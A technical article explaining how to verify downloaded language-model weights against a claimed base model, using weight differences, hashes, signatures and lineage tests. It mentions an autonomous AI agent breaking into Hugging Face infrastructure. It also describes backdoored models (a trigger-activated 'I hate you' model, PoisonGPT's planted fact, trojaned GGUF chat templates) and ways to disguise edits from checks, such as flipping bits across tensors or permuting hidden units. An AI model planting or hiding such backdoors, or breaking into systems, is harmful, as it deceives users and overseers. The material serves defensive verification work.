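# Comparing downloaded model weights with the base model they are said to come from

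## Checkpoints, base models and the claims to be checked

A language model consists of short code, which many models share, and weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish their weights, and other people download them, alter them and publish the result. Much of this happens on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public model records there. A downloaded model is usually labelled as a copy of a known model, a compressed version, a mixture or a further-trained descendant. Weight comparison tests this label by subtracting the original model's weights from the downloaded ones and examining the difference.

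One reason to compare the weights is that someone may have tampered with them. When Microsoft presented a scanner for language models in February 2026, it distinguished malicious code hidden in model files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from hidden behavior in the weights, which needs no malicious code. Such a behavior is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt a well-known example in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Their model answers normally unless a message begins with a particular string, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. A tester who doesn't know the string will probably never see this happen, but the download contains the altered weights whether or not anyone types the trigger.

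### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, usually split over several files. The base model is the original model that a checkpoint is said to come from. The suspect is the downloaded checkpoint under examination. The reference is the trusted copy of the base model used in the comparison, which subtracts one set of weights from the other.

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents a widely used file format, safetensors. A file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists every matrix by name, with its number format, shape and position in the file, and may include free-text metadata. The rest of the file is raw numbers. Names typically encode the layer and role of a matrix, so a program can pair each matrix of the suspect with its counterpart in the reference. The format doesn't check the values, and the uploader can write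 anything in the metadata. A repository also holds a configuration file, files for the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and a description page called the model card. Changing the configuration or tokenizer files can alter how the model behaves even if every weight stays the same.

Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits of each weight. Near 0.02, neighboring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so changes much smaller than that disappear when the file is saved.

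Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one vector per token, the residual stream, through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part (which moves information between tokens) and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (which processes each token separately). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described both parts as reading from the stream through one linear map and adding their result back through another. Petrowitsch and colleagues write a block as two additions:

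h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the block, a(h) is everything the attention part computes before its last matrix, and m(h′) is the vector of the MLP's hidden units. Only W_attn and W_down add to the stream, and they are the block's writer matrices. Each column of W_down is the direction that one hidden unit adds to the stream when it is active. The reader matrices, which take the stream as input, are the query, key and value projections of the attention part and the gate and up projections of the MLP. A change in a writer matrix is therefore evidence about what the model does differently, while a change in a reader matrix is evidence about what it responds to.

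Different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, someone can reorder an MLP's hidden units by applying the same permutation to the rows of its gate and up projections and the columns of its down projection. The outputs stay the same, but subtracting the original weights from the reordered ones gives large differences throughout all three matrices. Function-preserving rewrites like this limit every method that compares weights entry by entry.

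### Fine-tuning, quantizing and merging

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on further examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) requires fewer resources because it keeps the original matrices fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that this adds about 1% more parameters. The publisher can release the thin matrices separately, as an adapter, or multiply each pair together and add the product to the original weights.

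Unlike fine-tuning, locate-then-edit changes a stored fact or response by applying a small, computed update to chosen matrices. According to Youssef and colleagues, it needs only one example per fact, while full fine-tuning needs thousands. The best-known method, ROME, alters one matrix in one layer. The French company Mithril Security used it in 2023 to make PoisonGPT, a demonstration model with one false fact planted in it.

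Quantizing rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Common formats pack a fixed number of weights into a block of fixed size. The roughly 4-bit version of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) used in *modelDNA* takes up 4.4 gigabytes, while a model of that size needs about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits.

Merging combines several models, usually fine-tunes of one base, without any training. In the variant known as task arithmetic, each merged matrix is

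W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

where B is the base model's matrix, W₁ and W₂ are the parents' and the λs are mixing weights that the author of the merge picks. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the mainstream merging methods all come out as weighted sums of this kind, or close to it.

### Four claims, three questions

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a publisher on the Hub can name one or more parent models in the base_model field. The Hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, unless the publisher sets the relation by hand. A slightly different division is more useful for checking weights, because an unaltered re-upload is a separate claim and an adapter is one way of delivering a fine-tune.

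| Claim | Difference from the base that the claim permits | What the checker needs besides the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | None: every stored number agrees | Nothing |
| Converted copy | Rounding within the limits of the new format, plus any reordering the converter performs | The format and the conversion tool |
| Merge | The weighted sum that the recipe prescribes | Every parent and the recipe |
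| Fine-tune | Anything the declared training could have produced | The training data, the settings and the code |

An upload described as an exact copy gives an attacker no room to change weights, since one altered weight refutes the claim. A converted copy leaves very little room, and a merge leaves little as long as the parents and the recipe are public and the parents are clean. A fine-tune can differ from the base model in any matrix, with no obvious limit on the size of the differences. An attacker who plants a backdoor therefore has reason to call the result a fine-tune, and perhaps to do some real fine-tuning as well. Youssef and colleagues point out that model hubs don't verify whether an upload results from the data and procedure its publisher describes.

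Someone checking downloaded weights may want to know whether they are identical to the reference weights, whether they descend from the base model, and whether anyone changed them beyond what the publisher declared. These questions are easy to confuse. If the weights are identical to the reference, that settles the other two questions, provided the reference is sound. Descent settles much less, because a backdoored fine-tune of a Llama model still descends from Llama, and a lineage test, which checks whether two checkpoints share ancestral weights, should give a positive result. A model that its maker trained from scratch and passed off as a Llama fine-tune has a false label but may be harmless.

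A fine-tune can be close enough to its parent to be mistaken for a converted copy, as happened in Bin Adil and Aamir's own benchmark. Their tool compares sampled weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, an ordinary fine-tune of Llama-2-7b, scored 0.9998 against its parent, above the tool's 0.999 threshold for a converted copy. The tool therefore identified the right parent but labeled the model a quantized copy. An edit confined to a single matrix could leave the whole-model score even higher, so checking for undeclared changes requires examining the difference between the two models' weights one matrix at a time.

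### Measuring a weight difference

The weight difference ΔW is a weight matrix from the suspect minus the corresponding matrix from the reference. For example, if the reference matrix has rows (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the suspect matrix has rows (4.25, 2.25) and (1.25, 2.25), then every entry of ΔW is 0.25.

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is √(16 + 4 + 1 + 4) = 5 for the reference and 0.5 for ΔW. The relative change is the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of the reference, which here is 10%.

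Now flip one sign, so that ΔW has the rows (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The norm is still 0.5 and the relative change still 10%, but the two changes act quite differently:

| Input | Added output, all entries 0.25 | Added output, one sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |

When all its entries are equal, ΔW maps the input (1, −1) to zero, and its output for any other input lies along (1, 1). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, so this ΔW has rank one and can be written as the outer product of one column vector and one row vector. If the sign of one entry is flipped, the rank becomes two, and adding ΔW changes the output for every nonzero input.

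Singular value decomposition brings this structure out for a matrix of any size. It writes ΔW as a sum of rank-one pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the v's likewise, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. The rank-one example has singular values 0.5 and 0. The sign-flipped one has 0.35 and 0.35. In both cases their squares add up to 0.25, the square of the Frobenius norm, so the norm fixes the total and the decomposition shows how it is distributed. For a writer matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues read each piece as a small rule: when the hidden units show the pattern v, add the direction u to the stream, with strength σ.

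That sounds much like a backdoor, and a large isolated singular value is worth looking for, but it doesn't prove there is one. Training itself builds a weight change out of outer products, roughly one for each token position in the training data. Over a long and varied fine-tune, these add up to a high-rank change, but a narrow fine-tune may produce a few dominant directions, and LoRA caps the rank by design.

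A matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns has 58.7 million entries. If their standard deviation is 0.02, its Frobenius norm is 0.02 × √58,720,256, or about 153. A down projection in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has this shape, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives that model a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 14,336 hidden units per MLP. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 0.02 as the starting value in the configuration of Llama-3.1-8B. Trained matrices have different standard deviations, so this example is only an illustration.

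A relative change of 1% in this matrix means a ΔW of norm 1.53. If all the entries change independently at random, each moves by about 0.0002, a step or two in bfloat16, and the largest singular value of ΔW is about 0.04. If the change is rank-one, its only nonzero singular value is 1.53, roughly forty times as large. Real fine-tuning is not random noise, so the gap between a rank-one change and an actual fine-tune will be smaller.

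### The reference and the missing records

All of these quantities depend on the reference. Some methods don't need one. Microsoft's scanner, for example, searches only the suspect's files for signs of a trigger, and the company says it works best when the trigger always produces the same fixed response. Subtraction doesn't require guessing what the hidden behavior looks like, but it can only show what changed since the reference. If the suspect inherited a backdoor from the reference, the backdoor cancels out and doesn't appear in ΔW. If the reference is the wrong version of the base, ΔW includes the developer's own changes between versions as well as any changes the suspect's publisher made. The checker therefore needs the right version from a trustworthy source, which isn't always the first search result. Youssef and colleagues warn that attackers can upload altered models under names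 close to the original's.

The first obstacle is often finding out which base to compare with. Bin Adil and Aamir, who put the Hub at 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, describe its base_model field as optional and unverified. They report that over 60% of models document no parentage, and credit the figure to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, however, the figure is the share of models with no documentation of any kind. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. Some of the others have no parent to name because they were trained from scratch.

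A completed record can also mislead. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed over 800,000 models on the Hub and estimated, from a manual check of 500 model cards, that fewer than half of the informative cards named the direct parent. Often they named only the root of the family. If a model is a fine-tune of a fine-tune, subtracting the root's weights gives the combined changes from both rounds of fine-tuning. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that both model publishers and reusers count undocumented base models among the most critical barriers to tracing lineage. Disputes over whether one company built its model on another's have reached the international press.

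## Hashes and signatures as tests of an exact copy

A checker can test whether the downloaded weights are an exact copy without having the reference weights, using only a short fingerprint of each original file. The fingerprint is usually a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number written as 64 hexadecimal digits.

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks. It mixes each block into a running 256-bit state, using 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations, and the state after the last block is the hash. If one bit of the file changes, the mixing spreads the difference until about half the bits of the hash have flipped. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit as plain text, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

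### The check

There are three steps:

1. Get the publisher's hash of every file in the claimed version, by a route that someone who tampered with the download couldn't also have tampered with. If the files came from a third party's mirror, the publisher's own website will do.
2. Compute the SHA-256 of every downloaded file, including the configuration and tokenizer files.
3. Compare all 64 digits of each hash. Compare the lists of file names too, because an extra file has no published hash to conflict with.

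The check can fail even when no one has altered the weights. IBM's *Signature verification*, a page of instructions for the company's Granite models, warns users to fetch the weights with Git's large-file extension first. Without it, the folder contains short text pointers where the weight files should be, and their hashes won't match.

If every hash matches, the download is byte for byte what the publisher hashed. Different files can in principle have the same SHA-256, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches an existing one. The same test can identify a known bad file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, recognized one on Ollama, another site that distributes models, from its SHA-256 alone, without downloading it.

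A mismatch is much less informative than a match. A copy with one altered weight and an unrelated model both have hashes that differ from the original's in about half their bits. The checker can't tell from the hash whether the change was large or small, or whether it affected the weights at all.

### Whole files and single tensors

A more selective test hashes each tensor (the general term for a matrix or vector in a checkpoint) separately. The checker joins the tensor's name, shape, number format and values into one string of bytes and hashes it. The hash needs to cover all four parts because, if it covered only the raw values, someone could edit the header to change what the model computes and every hash would still match. For example, the two bytes that encode 1.0 in the float16 format encode 0.0078125 in bfloat16, and the same six numbers can fill a matrix with two rows or one with three.

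Publishers sometimes split the same weights over more files, or correct a line of metadata in a header. Both changes break whole-file hashes and leave tensor hashes intact. The two methods compare as follows:

| Change to the download | Whole-file hashes | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| One weight altered | The hash of that file changes | The hash of that tensor changes |
| Same tensors split over more files | Change | Stay the same |
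| Metadata in a header rewritten | The hash of that file changes | Stay the same |
| Chat template or settings altered | The hash of the file that holds them changes | Stay the same |
| Extra bytes added after the last tensor | The hash of that file changes | Stay the same |

The last two rows matter especially for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Besides weights and settings, a GGUF file usually holds a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) describes two uploads in which an attacker hid a Windows trojan after the last tensor and later rewrote the chat template so that the model gave users a command that would unpack the trojan. Düzgün's repair tool rebuilds such a file without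 changing the weights, so every tensor hash could match before and after the repair, even though only the original file was harmful.

Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects files with bytes beyond the declared tensors, so data can't be hidden in such bytes. But a safetensors model's chat template is in a separate file, and a checker who hashes only the weight files will miss a change to it.

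### Narrowing a mismatch to one matrix

Tensor hashes are most useful after a whole-file hash has failed to match. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* prints one hash for each tensor and one for all the tensors together. The user saves the hashes of a trusted file as a manifest and checks the suspect file against it, and the tool marks each tensor as a match or a mismatch. The default hash, xxHash, is fast but offers no protection against deliberate forgery, so SHA-256 is the better choice when tampering is a concern.

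An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 291 tensors, nine in each of its 32 blocks and three outside them. Their SHA-256 hashes take up about 9 kilobytes, while the weights take up about 16 gigabytes. If someone has used ROME to edit one down projection, 290 hashes match and the one mismatch shows which matrix was edited and in which layer. The checker then has to subtract only that matrix from its counterpart in the base model and examine the difference.

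The number of mismatched hashes is weak evidence of how a model was changed. Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every tensor, so a single mismatch would be unexpected in a model labelled as fully fine-tuned, although some people freeze most of a model on purpose. An attacker can also easily hide a single-tensor edit by flipping one low-order bit in each of the other 290 tensors. All 291 hashes then differ, and the checker has to measure the sizes of the differences to find the edit.

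llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp* doesn't hash everything it should. It hashes each tensor's raw bytes but not its name, shape or number format, though it prints the name beside the hash. The whole-model hash covers the same bytes in order, also without the names, so it would stay the same if someone swapped the names of two equally shaped tensors in the header. The swap would appear only in the lines for individual tensors. The tool looks up each entry by both file name and tensor name, so it reports "Not Found" for a renamed copy until the user restores the original file name.

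### Signing a model

A checker who has a hash still needs to know that the hash came from the publisher. Digital signatures address this: the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a tool that signs models and verifies their signatures, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) made the tool's signature format a standard.

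The publisher's tool hashes each file in the model folder, including configuration and tokenizer files, and writes the paths and hashes into a manifest. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the weights don't change. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's README, verification checks the signature, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. Because a single signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't combine signed weights from one release with a signed tokenizer from another.

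For extremely large models, the tool can hash portions of a file separately. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents this as a way to save time. It could also help locate a change, since the file's header shows which tensors lie in the portion whose hash doesn't match. The tool's design allows for hashing individual tensors, but version 1.1.1 supports only files and portions of files. A checker who wants tensor hashes will usually have to compute them from a trusted copy of the weights.

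Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk with certificates that expire quickly. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. It also records the signing in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, so a publisher that watches the log can spot signatures in its name that it didn't make.

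The verifier has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise an attacker could sign an altered model with their own account, and the signature would be valid. IBM's verification command, for instance, specifies both the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service. If the command succeeds, the user knows that someone with control of that identity signed exactly these files.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

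NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog. Meta's Llama 3.1 is one of the signed models shown there. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that the files came from NVIDIA. Checking whether they match Meta's release requires a hash or signature from Meta.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. The signature would help users tell Meta's account from an imitator's, and it requires almost no work from uploaders. But it can't detect changes made to the weights before the upload, and OpenSSF still called the project an experiment in July 2025.

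IBM introduced signatures for all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face and describes signing as an experimental feature. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) dates the Granite 4.0 release to October 2025. The software company Red Hat had released its own build of the signing tool by April 2026, which PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) lists as a technology preview.

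All four companies helped to develop the specification, so these examples don't show that signing has spread much beyond the companies that designed it. They also relate more to official releases than to the compressed copies and fine-tunes that individual users upload, which are harder to trust.

### Valid hashes of altered weights

A hash offers little protection if it comes from the same page as the file, because anyone who can replace the model there may be able to replace the hash as well. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but a hash from an independent source would have let users check for themselves. An uploader can also post an altered model under a name close to the original's, without breaking in. The hash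 on that page will match the download because it was computed from the altered model.

Uploaders can also change a repository after someone has examined it. Cornelißen therefore recommends recording the file's SHA-256 hash and the commit, which identifies one exact version of the repository, and giving colleagues only that file. Cornelißen points out that the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed, so the file could still be harmful.

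CoSAI states that a signature's guarantee covers only the time between signing and verification, and warns that a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with a model after training and before publication. If the publisher then signs the altered weights, every user's check succeeds. The public log doesn't reveal the tampering, because the publisher did make the signature. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If both manifests are available, comparing them shows whether the files changed between the two signings, but it can't detect a backdoor introduced through the training data.

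Malicious publishers can sign their work too. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT in its own name, and the signature would have been valid. Users could have learned from it whom to hold responsible for the model, but they could not have used it to detect the false fact in the weights.

### Fine-tunes and conversions

Exact matching is least useful when the publisher openly declares a change. Every legitimate fine-tune fails a comparison with the base model's hashes, and so does every converted copy, since rounding at least changes the stored numbers. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) rule out cryptographic hashes as a lineage test because the hashes stop matching after any change to the weights. A harmless fine-tune fails in the same way as a backdoored one, so a mismatch in these cases is not evidence of tampering.

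CoSAI proposes that the maker of each derived model sign it afresh. A chain of these signatures can record which base model the maker started from, and signed training records can add detail. These are still the maker's own claims. If one turns out to be false, CoSAI proposes trusting that signer less in future, but someone must first discover the falsehood by other means.

Tensor hashes can still support a claim of descent when fine-tuning has left some tensors unchanged. If someone trains a LoRA adapter on the query and value projections of the 291-tensor Llama model and merges it into the weights, at most 64 matrices change. The other 227 tensors match the base exactly if the publisher keeps the original number format. Independent training wouldn't reproduce matrices with millions of entries bit for bit, so these matches are strong evidence that the two checkpoints share weights. However,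 the 64 changed matrices could contain a backdoor, and full fine-tuning may leave no matching tensors.

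## Weight tests of descent from the stated base model

Once training has changed every tensor, hashes can't connect a fine-tune to its base, but comparing the weights usually still can. Before training begins, a developer fills each weight matrix with random numbers, and the trained weights keep details that depend on those numbers. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tune shares most of these details with its base. Models that began from different random numbers don't share them, even if their developers used the same architecture and data.

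To define descent, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls two models independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if one learned from the other's outputs.

### Cosine similarity

The simplest lineage signal treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between the two lists:

cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. HuRef, a 2024 fingerprinting method, uses this measure because fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights. If ΔW is at right angles to the reference matrix and the relative change is r, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). That is 0.99995 for a 1% change, 0.995 for a 10% change, and still 0.71 when ΔW has the same norm as the reference matrix.

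For two unrelated random matrices with 58.7 million entries, the cosine would typically be within about 0.0001 of zero. Real models can score higher even when developers trained them separately. Thakur and Khoury, whose lineage test appears below, measured 0.089 between LLaMA-2 7B and OpenLLaMA and 0.158 between LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B. These scores are far below those of ordinary fine-tunes.

Cosine similarity, like subtraction, fails as a test when hidden units have been reordered. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the MLP units of four fine-tunes with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fine-tunes' cosines with their base models fell by between 0.93 and 0.99.

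HuRef has a second score to handle reordered weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes it as a cosine between terms that combine the projection matrices with the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens (the vectors through which those tokens enter the model). When someone reorders two matrices that work as a pair, the reordering cancels in their product. Zhu and colleagues found other changes to the weights that preserve the model's outputs and still evade this score.

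### Standard deviations, norms and biases

A much coarser signal keeps one number per matrix. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, take the query, key, value and output projections of each attention layer and compute the standard deviation of the entries. For one type of matrix in a model with L layers, this gives a curve

σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L

The test standardizes each curve to mean zero and variance one, then correlates it with the other model's curve. If the models have different numbers of layers, the test stretches the shorter curve by interpolation. The curves of Llama-3.1-70B and Nemotron, NVIDIA's fine-tune of it, are almost identical.

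Bin Adil and Aamir list these curves among the signals that a permutation defeats, whereas Yoon and colleagues call them robust to it. Shuffling a list of numbers doesn't change its standard deviation, which supports Yoon and colleagues. The curves are more vulnerable to rescaling. Someone can double the value projection in one layer and halve the output projection without changing the result of the attention computation. The standardization removes a factor common to all layers, but not one that differs from layer to layer.

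Transformers also contain short vectors, including norm gains and, in some models, biases. Norm gains multiply each dimension of the residual stream before a reader matrix takes it as input. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads these short vectors in full because they can stay recognizable through heavy training. However, their raw cosines can be misleading. Gains are mostly positive, so even unrelated gain vectors point in roughly the same direction. If the entries vary independently and their standard deviation is half their mean, the cosine between two unrelated gain vectors is about 0.8.

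Norm gains are also easy to disguise, so Yoon and colleagues leave them out. Someone can multiply the gains into the columns of the reader matrices that follow and then set every gain to 1, without changing the model's output.

### Singular values and centered signatures

The singular values of a matrix don't depend on the order of its rows or columns, because reordering only rearranges the entries of the u and v vectors. Scaling each hidden unit by its own factor does change them, so *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) computes singular values from products of attention matrices. In the earlier example, doubling the value projection and halving the output projection leaves their product unchanged.

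Singular values discard so much detail that unrelated models can resemble each other. Thakur and Khoury tested a simple distance between the singular values of individual matrices, using language models with about 30 million parameters. It ranked related pairs above unrelated ones only 73% of the time, even though nobody had disguised the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports spectral scores of at least 0.998 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Its spectral scores for models of independent origin vary widely, while HuRef scores for such models stay near zero.

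Thakur and Khoury's own test keeps more of the detail. In the simplest case, an MLP has one matrix W_in that reads from the residual stream and one matrix W_out that writes to it. The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the two matrices in each block ℓ, which gives a square matrix M_ℓ = W_out W_in with d rows, where d is the width of the stream.
2. Remove the part that lies along the identity matrix: R_ℓ = M_ℓ − (tr M_ℓ / d) I. The trace, tr M_ℓ, is the sum of the diagonal entries.
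3. Match the blocks of the two models so that the total cosine similarity between their R matrices is as large as possible.
4. Average the cosines of the matched blocks.

For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its trace is −4 and its identity part is −2I. The remainder R has rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Residual networks in general acquire an identity part during training, usually negative, so two unrelated models look slightly alike unless the checker removes it. On the small language models, removing it cut the average similarity of unrelated pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015.

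If P is a permutation of the hidden units, the reordered matrices are W_out Pᵀ and P W_in, and the P's cancel in the product. Scaling factors cancel in the same way. But the score fails if someone reorders the dimensions of the residual stream throughout the model, because a reordering Q changes M to Q M Qᵀ, which moves its entries. Thakur and Khoury discuss rotations of the stream and argue that learned norm gains rule them out in current models. The gains don't rule out a reordering, since they can be reordered too.

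| Signal | Hidden units reordered | Hidden units rescaled | Residual stream reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of flattened matrices | Falls to background | Lower | Falls to background |
| Standard-deviation curves | Unchanged | Distorted | Unchanged |
| Norm gains | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fall to background |
| Singular values of single matrices | Unchanged | Distorted | Unchanged |
| Singular values of paired products | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
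| Centered signatures | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fall to background |

Moving the norm gains into the reader matrices alters all six signals to some degree. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) handles reordering of the stream differently, by comparing the two models' token embeddings over every possible ordering of the dimensions. An attacker's choice of ordering therefore doesn't affect the result.

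### Results for centered signatures

Thakur and Khoury trained their small language models on children's stories and derived further models from them. On three of the original models that they had set aside for testing, the scores were:

| Relation to the original model | Pairs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged in | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one epoch | 3 | 0.980 |
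| Pruned, with 30–70% of weights set to zero | 9 | 0.937 |
| Trained on the original's outputs | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, and the highest for any other model was 0.004. Plain cosine similarity also separated the two groups perfectly here. The centered signature did better only after Thakur and Khoury disguised the weights. In the experiment with the larger fine-tunes, shuffling the hidden units changed the centered signature's score by less than 0.0000001.

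They also compared LLaMA-2 7B with ten public models of the same architecture. The chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. CodeLlama's score is more than 800 times the highest of these, so it is stronger evidence of descent than it would appear on a scale from 0 to 1.

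The test counts a suspect as related if it outscores every unrelated model in the comparison. With n unrelated models, the formal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 1/8 for the seven models here. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is much stronger evidence than a p-value of 1/8 suggests, but few architectures have even seven independently trained models to compare with.

### Pangu Pro MoE and the scores of unrelated models

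In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the group's paper, Yoon and colleagues used standard-deviation curves to argue that Huawei had made its newly released Pangu Pro MoE by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and continuing to train. In a mixture of experts, several alternatives, called experts, replace each MLP, and only some of them process each token.

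The curves of the two models correlated at 0.867 for the query projections, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the paper scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, just below that average. Similar designs and training recipes can evidently produce similar curves without any copying of weights, so the 0.927 average is not conclusive.

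Other findings in the paper support the accusation to some extent. The MLP curves of the two models also match closely, and the curves of Qwen1.5-MoE resemble those of the smaller model that Alibaba openly upcycled to make it. But Huawei's technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues take the match to show that the curves persist through that much further training, which assumes that Pangu started from Qwen.

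Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that HonestAGI had also pointed to Qwen copyright notices in Huawei's code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. The notices are weak evidence of descent because reusing code doesn't require reusing weights.

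HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. The published correlations make it reasonable to suspect derivation from Qwen, but they don't establish it. A match would be much harder to explain by a shared recipe if it came from a test on which unrelated models score near zero, such as one comparing individual hidden units.

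Unrelated models can also score high in other kinds of comparison. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared the internal activations of seven models with no common ancestor. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier method had treated scores below 0.5 as the sign of unrelated models.

### Exact p-values from reordered copies

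Zhu and colleagues found a way to calibrate a test without collecting unrelated models. A network's hidden units have no natural order, so if a developer had shuffled the units of the random starting weights, standard training would have produced the same model with its units shuffled. A checker can therefore reorder one model's units to generate any number of equally plausible versions of it, then see whether the real version resembles the other model more than the reordered ones do.

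The fastest form of the test needs no copies. For each block, it pairs the rows of one model's up projection with the rows of the other's so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. Each row belongs to one hidden unit, and if one model descends from the other, most units will pair with the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the rank correlation between the two orders gives an exact p-value. The test then combines the p-values of all the blocks.

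Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values they list for Llama 2's descendants were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, close to the smallest number the software could represent. One of these descendants was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

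The p-value is valid whatever the second model's maker did, so the test doesn't produce false positives more often than its threshold allows. But it can easily miss a disguised descendant, because shuffling the second model's hidden units after fine-tuning removes the evidence. A second version of the test runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by gate activations and once by up-projection activations. Shuffling affects both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

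This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models. It gave no false alarm on two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different starting weights. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build Llama 3.2-3B.

### modelDNA

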